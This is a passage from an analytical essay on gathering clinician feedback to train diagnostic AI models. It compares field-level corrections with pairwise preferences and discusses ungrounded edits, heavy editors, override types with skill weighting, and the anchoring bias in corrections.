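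These figures weight all bits equally, but only comparisons show how much one error matters relative to another, and mostly when each output is wrong somewhere the other is right. With six fields and a 10% error rate, only about 17% of random pairs are like this, so getting one such comparison takes about 39 minutes of clinician time. At a 2% error rate, only about 1% are, and the time rises to roughly ten hours. Finding these pairs by chance therefore takes too long when the model is accurate, and a project has to select them or create them by inserting a different error into each of two good outputs.

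Developers can also reuse field corrections, an advantage that the bit count doesn't include. Once a clinician has established that the pneumonia is in the right lower lobe, software can check the location in every later output for the same patient without her. "A is better than B" doesn't directly evaluate a third output, C. Rubrics can also be reused. A rubric takes 17.7 minutes, less time than checking three outputs in the example above, provided that a language model can apply it accurately. Reuse works best for fields with one right value and less well for the choice of next test, where several options may be acceptable and the best one may depend on the diagnosis.

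### Corrections made during ordinary work

So far the model covers only clinicians who open a case just to give feedback. A doctor who uses a diagnostic model at work has to read the case and check the output anyway. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians reviewed AI drafts for 24 cases and changed an estimated 8.3% of the content. They reported no significant time savings, because they were responsible for the reports and still had to verify everything. The checking that field-level feedback requires is therefore already part of the doctor's job.

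Field-level feedback then takes very little extra time. If a clinician corrects 0.6 fields per patient on average and spends five seconds choosing a reason for each correction, the feedback adds three seconds per patient. A holistic preference would require her to read a second output that she doesn't need and choose between the two, which adds 1.5 minutes in the example. Over 20 patients a day, that adds up to half an hour, compared with one minute for field-level feedback.

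Corrections that take clinicians little time to make can still take a lot of work to use, because clinicians make them to finish a patient's record rather than to train a model. *Actionable Feedback* draws on 30,000 visits for which an AI product had drafted notes. It estimates that more than 45% of the edited notes contain at least one ungrounded edit, meaning that the clinician added or changed something the model could not have known from its input, perhaps after examining the patient or seeing a new test result. Even when such an edit is correct, training a model to reproduce it teaches the model to state facts it has no evidence for.

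The researchers tested this on summaries of 5,821 hospital stays. They could not publish real edits, so they used GPT-5.5 to simulate them by moving a draft closer to a clinician's summary. Training on all the edits made the models' summaries more like the clinicians' but less faithful to the records. For one model, Qwen-2.5-7B, a score for matching medical terms rose from 0.25 to 0.38, while a rating of factual accuracy fell from 3.39 to 1.94 out of 5. When the researchers first reversed the edits that the records didn't support, the models generally kept much of the improvement with little or no loss of accuracy.

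Nurse practitioners checked the result on ten hospital stays. In eight, they found that the record supported the original model's output better than that of the model trained on all edits. After filtering, the trained model's output was at least as well supported as the original's in nine. The sample is small, and the filter makes mistakes. For one of the models, it agreed with clinicians 78% of the time on whether an edit was grounded. It agreed with them only 52% of the time on whether an edit reflected personal taste, a question on which the nurse practitioners often disagreed with each other. A project that used real edits would therefore save time on collection but need clinicians' time to validate the filter.

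Some clinicians also supply far more feedback than others. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) divides 207 clinicians into three groups by how they edited AI drafts. Most (175) made moderate changes, 28 made very large ones, and 4 changed almost nothing. The heavy editors' average net reduction in medical terms was about seven times that of the moderate editors. If every clinician had contributed the same number of notes, the 28 heavy editors would account for over half of the total reduction. Specialty didn't significantly explain the difference, so a model trained with equal weight on every edit might mainly learn the habits of a few people.

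Paid annotation doesn't remove this problem. Four clinicians reviewed rubrics for *CLR-voyance* (2026), and one of them wrote 275 of the 387 comments without modifying or adding any criteria, so counting only her edits would miss nearly all of her feedback.

### Learning from overrides

Singh and colleagues propose a way to learn from clinicians' everyday decisions to accept, modify or reject recommendations without treating all these decisions as the same kind of evidence. They want each response to take one or two clicks, and consider even ten seconds too long, because a clinician may handle dozens of recommendations an hour. They estimate that a clinician with 200 chronically ill patients would respond to 400 to 600 recommendations a week, which would take 67 to 100 minutes at ten seconds each.

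They call any departure from the recommendation an override and distinguish five types. The examples below apply these types to the man with pneumonia, for whom the model has recommended hospital assessment today.

| Type of override | Example | What the developers should update |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The clinician knows that a hospital team has already seen him this morning | The patient information that the model receives |
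| Judgment | She has the same information but thinks he needs an ambulance | The reward model |
| Workflow | She agrees, but the assessment unit has closed for the day | Nothing: they should discard the override |
| Protocol | Her clinic requires a second oxygen reading before any referral | The model's information about local rules |
| Capability | She lacks the confidence to assess pneumonia and passes him to a specialist | The estimate of her skill, and perhaps the help she receives |

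Of the five types of override, only the judgment override is direct evidence that the recommendation was wrong, but all five would count as proof of a better answer if they were recorded as ordinary edit pairs. Clinicians don't say which type they are making, so a classifier has to infer it from what they changed, their past overrides, their colleagues' responses and any reason they selected. The large share of notes with ungrounded edits suggests that context overrides would be common.

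The proposal also gives more weight to skilled clinicians. Let κ be a clinician's estimated skill in one area of medicine, from 0 to 1. The weight is

β(κ) = β₀ + β₁κ,

where β₀ ensures that everyone counts a little and β₁ sets how much skill matters. The purpose is to prevent what Singh and colleagues call suppression bias, in which a model stops making good recommendations because many clinicians don't feel able to follow them. In their example, 70% of 50 clinicians have a skill of about 0.2 in treating heart failure and refer patients to a cardiologist instead of starting a recommended drug. Counting every response equally would teach the model that referral is better.

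The weighting fixes this only for some values of the two constants, and the paper doesn't give their values. In its formulas, β both weights each response and sets the steepness of the Bradley-Terry curve, so when the model initially scores the two actions equally, each response's influence is proportional to β². If the 15 skilled clinicians have a κ of 0.9 and β₁ is 1, a β₀ of 0.1 gives the unskilled majority a total influence of 35 × 0.3² = 3.2 and the skilled minority 15 × 1.0² = 15, so training favors the drug. With a β₀ of 2, the totals are 169 and 126, and training favors referral again.

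Estimating skill is harder still, because the system rates a clinician as skilled in an area when the current reward model predicts her responses well. A doctor who rightly disagrees with the model would then look less skilled, and her corrections would count for less. Singh and colleagues recognise this circularity and propose checking the reward model against what later happened to patients. That check needs careful causal analysis, because patients whose doctors override a recommendation may have been sicker to begin with. They also warn that a model can stop making a recommendation, which leaves clinicians no chance to show that the recommendation was right.

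The proposal is untested, although Altitude, the company where its authors work, already uses such a system with patients. The paper contains no results showing that the five types can be told apart or that weighting by skill improves recommendations.

### Anchoring and selective correction

A field that already contains an answer can influence the clinician checking it. This effect, called anchoring, makes corrections a biased sample of the model's errors. The ophthalmologists in the study by Sharma and colleagues edited only 34 of 144 drafts. They said they often left advice alone if it was "not completely wrong", even when they would have told the patient something else. One draft allowed a patient to wash their hair after a week, and the doctor left it unchanged but would have said two weeks.

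Doctors took 28 seconds on average to read and edit a draft, compared with 52 seconds to write a reply. But when they changed the draft, they took 50 seconds, so they saved almost no time. Unchanged drafts must have taken about 21 seconds. Correcting a draft therefore took roughly half a minute longer than accepting it, and a doctor in a hurry will spend that time only on errors that seem worth it. Choosing another value from a short list would be quicker than rewriting a sentence, which should make clinicians more willing to correct minor errors in a structured output.

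Reply length is further evidence of anchoring. Doctors said patients need short answers, and the replies they wrote themselves averaged 90 characters. Replies that started from a draft averaged 335, and those where the doctors edited the draft still averaged 264. Some of the gap may exist because typing is tedious. Other doctors, who didn't know how each reply had been produced, rated the draft-based replies as more accurate, more complete and less harmful. So the drafts improved the replies, but the final text is poor evidence of what the doctors would have said on their own.

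Clinicians correct only some errors, which also affects what a reward model learns from edit pairs. Errors that a clinician tolerates produce no pair, and treating untouched fields as confirmed labels those errors as correct. Many of the changes doctors do make don't fix errors. Of 142 changes that doctors made, either by editing directly or by telling GPT-4o what to change, 27 corrected wrong or ambiguous content and 63 deleted unnecessary detail. When doctors editing directly disagreed strongly with a draft, they tended to delete all of it and start again, which removes the one-field contrast that makes edit pairs useful.

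Holistic preferences are less prone to this bias. If outputs A and B both say "clinic visit within a week" and the clinician overlooks the mistake, her choice between them neither corrects nor reinforces it.

A project that relies on corrections can measure the bias by having clinicians enter the urgency for a random sample of patients before seeing the model's value. If these blind entries differ from the model's in 10% of cases, but clinicians change only 6% of the values they can see, then about four in ten disagreements go uncorrected because of anchoring and tolerance. At 30 seconds each, 500 blind entries would take about four hours and estimate the 10% figure to within about 2.6 percentage points.
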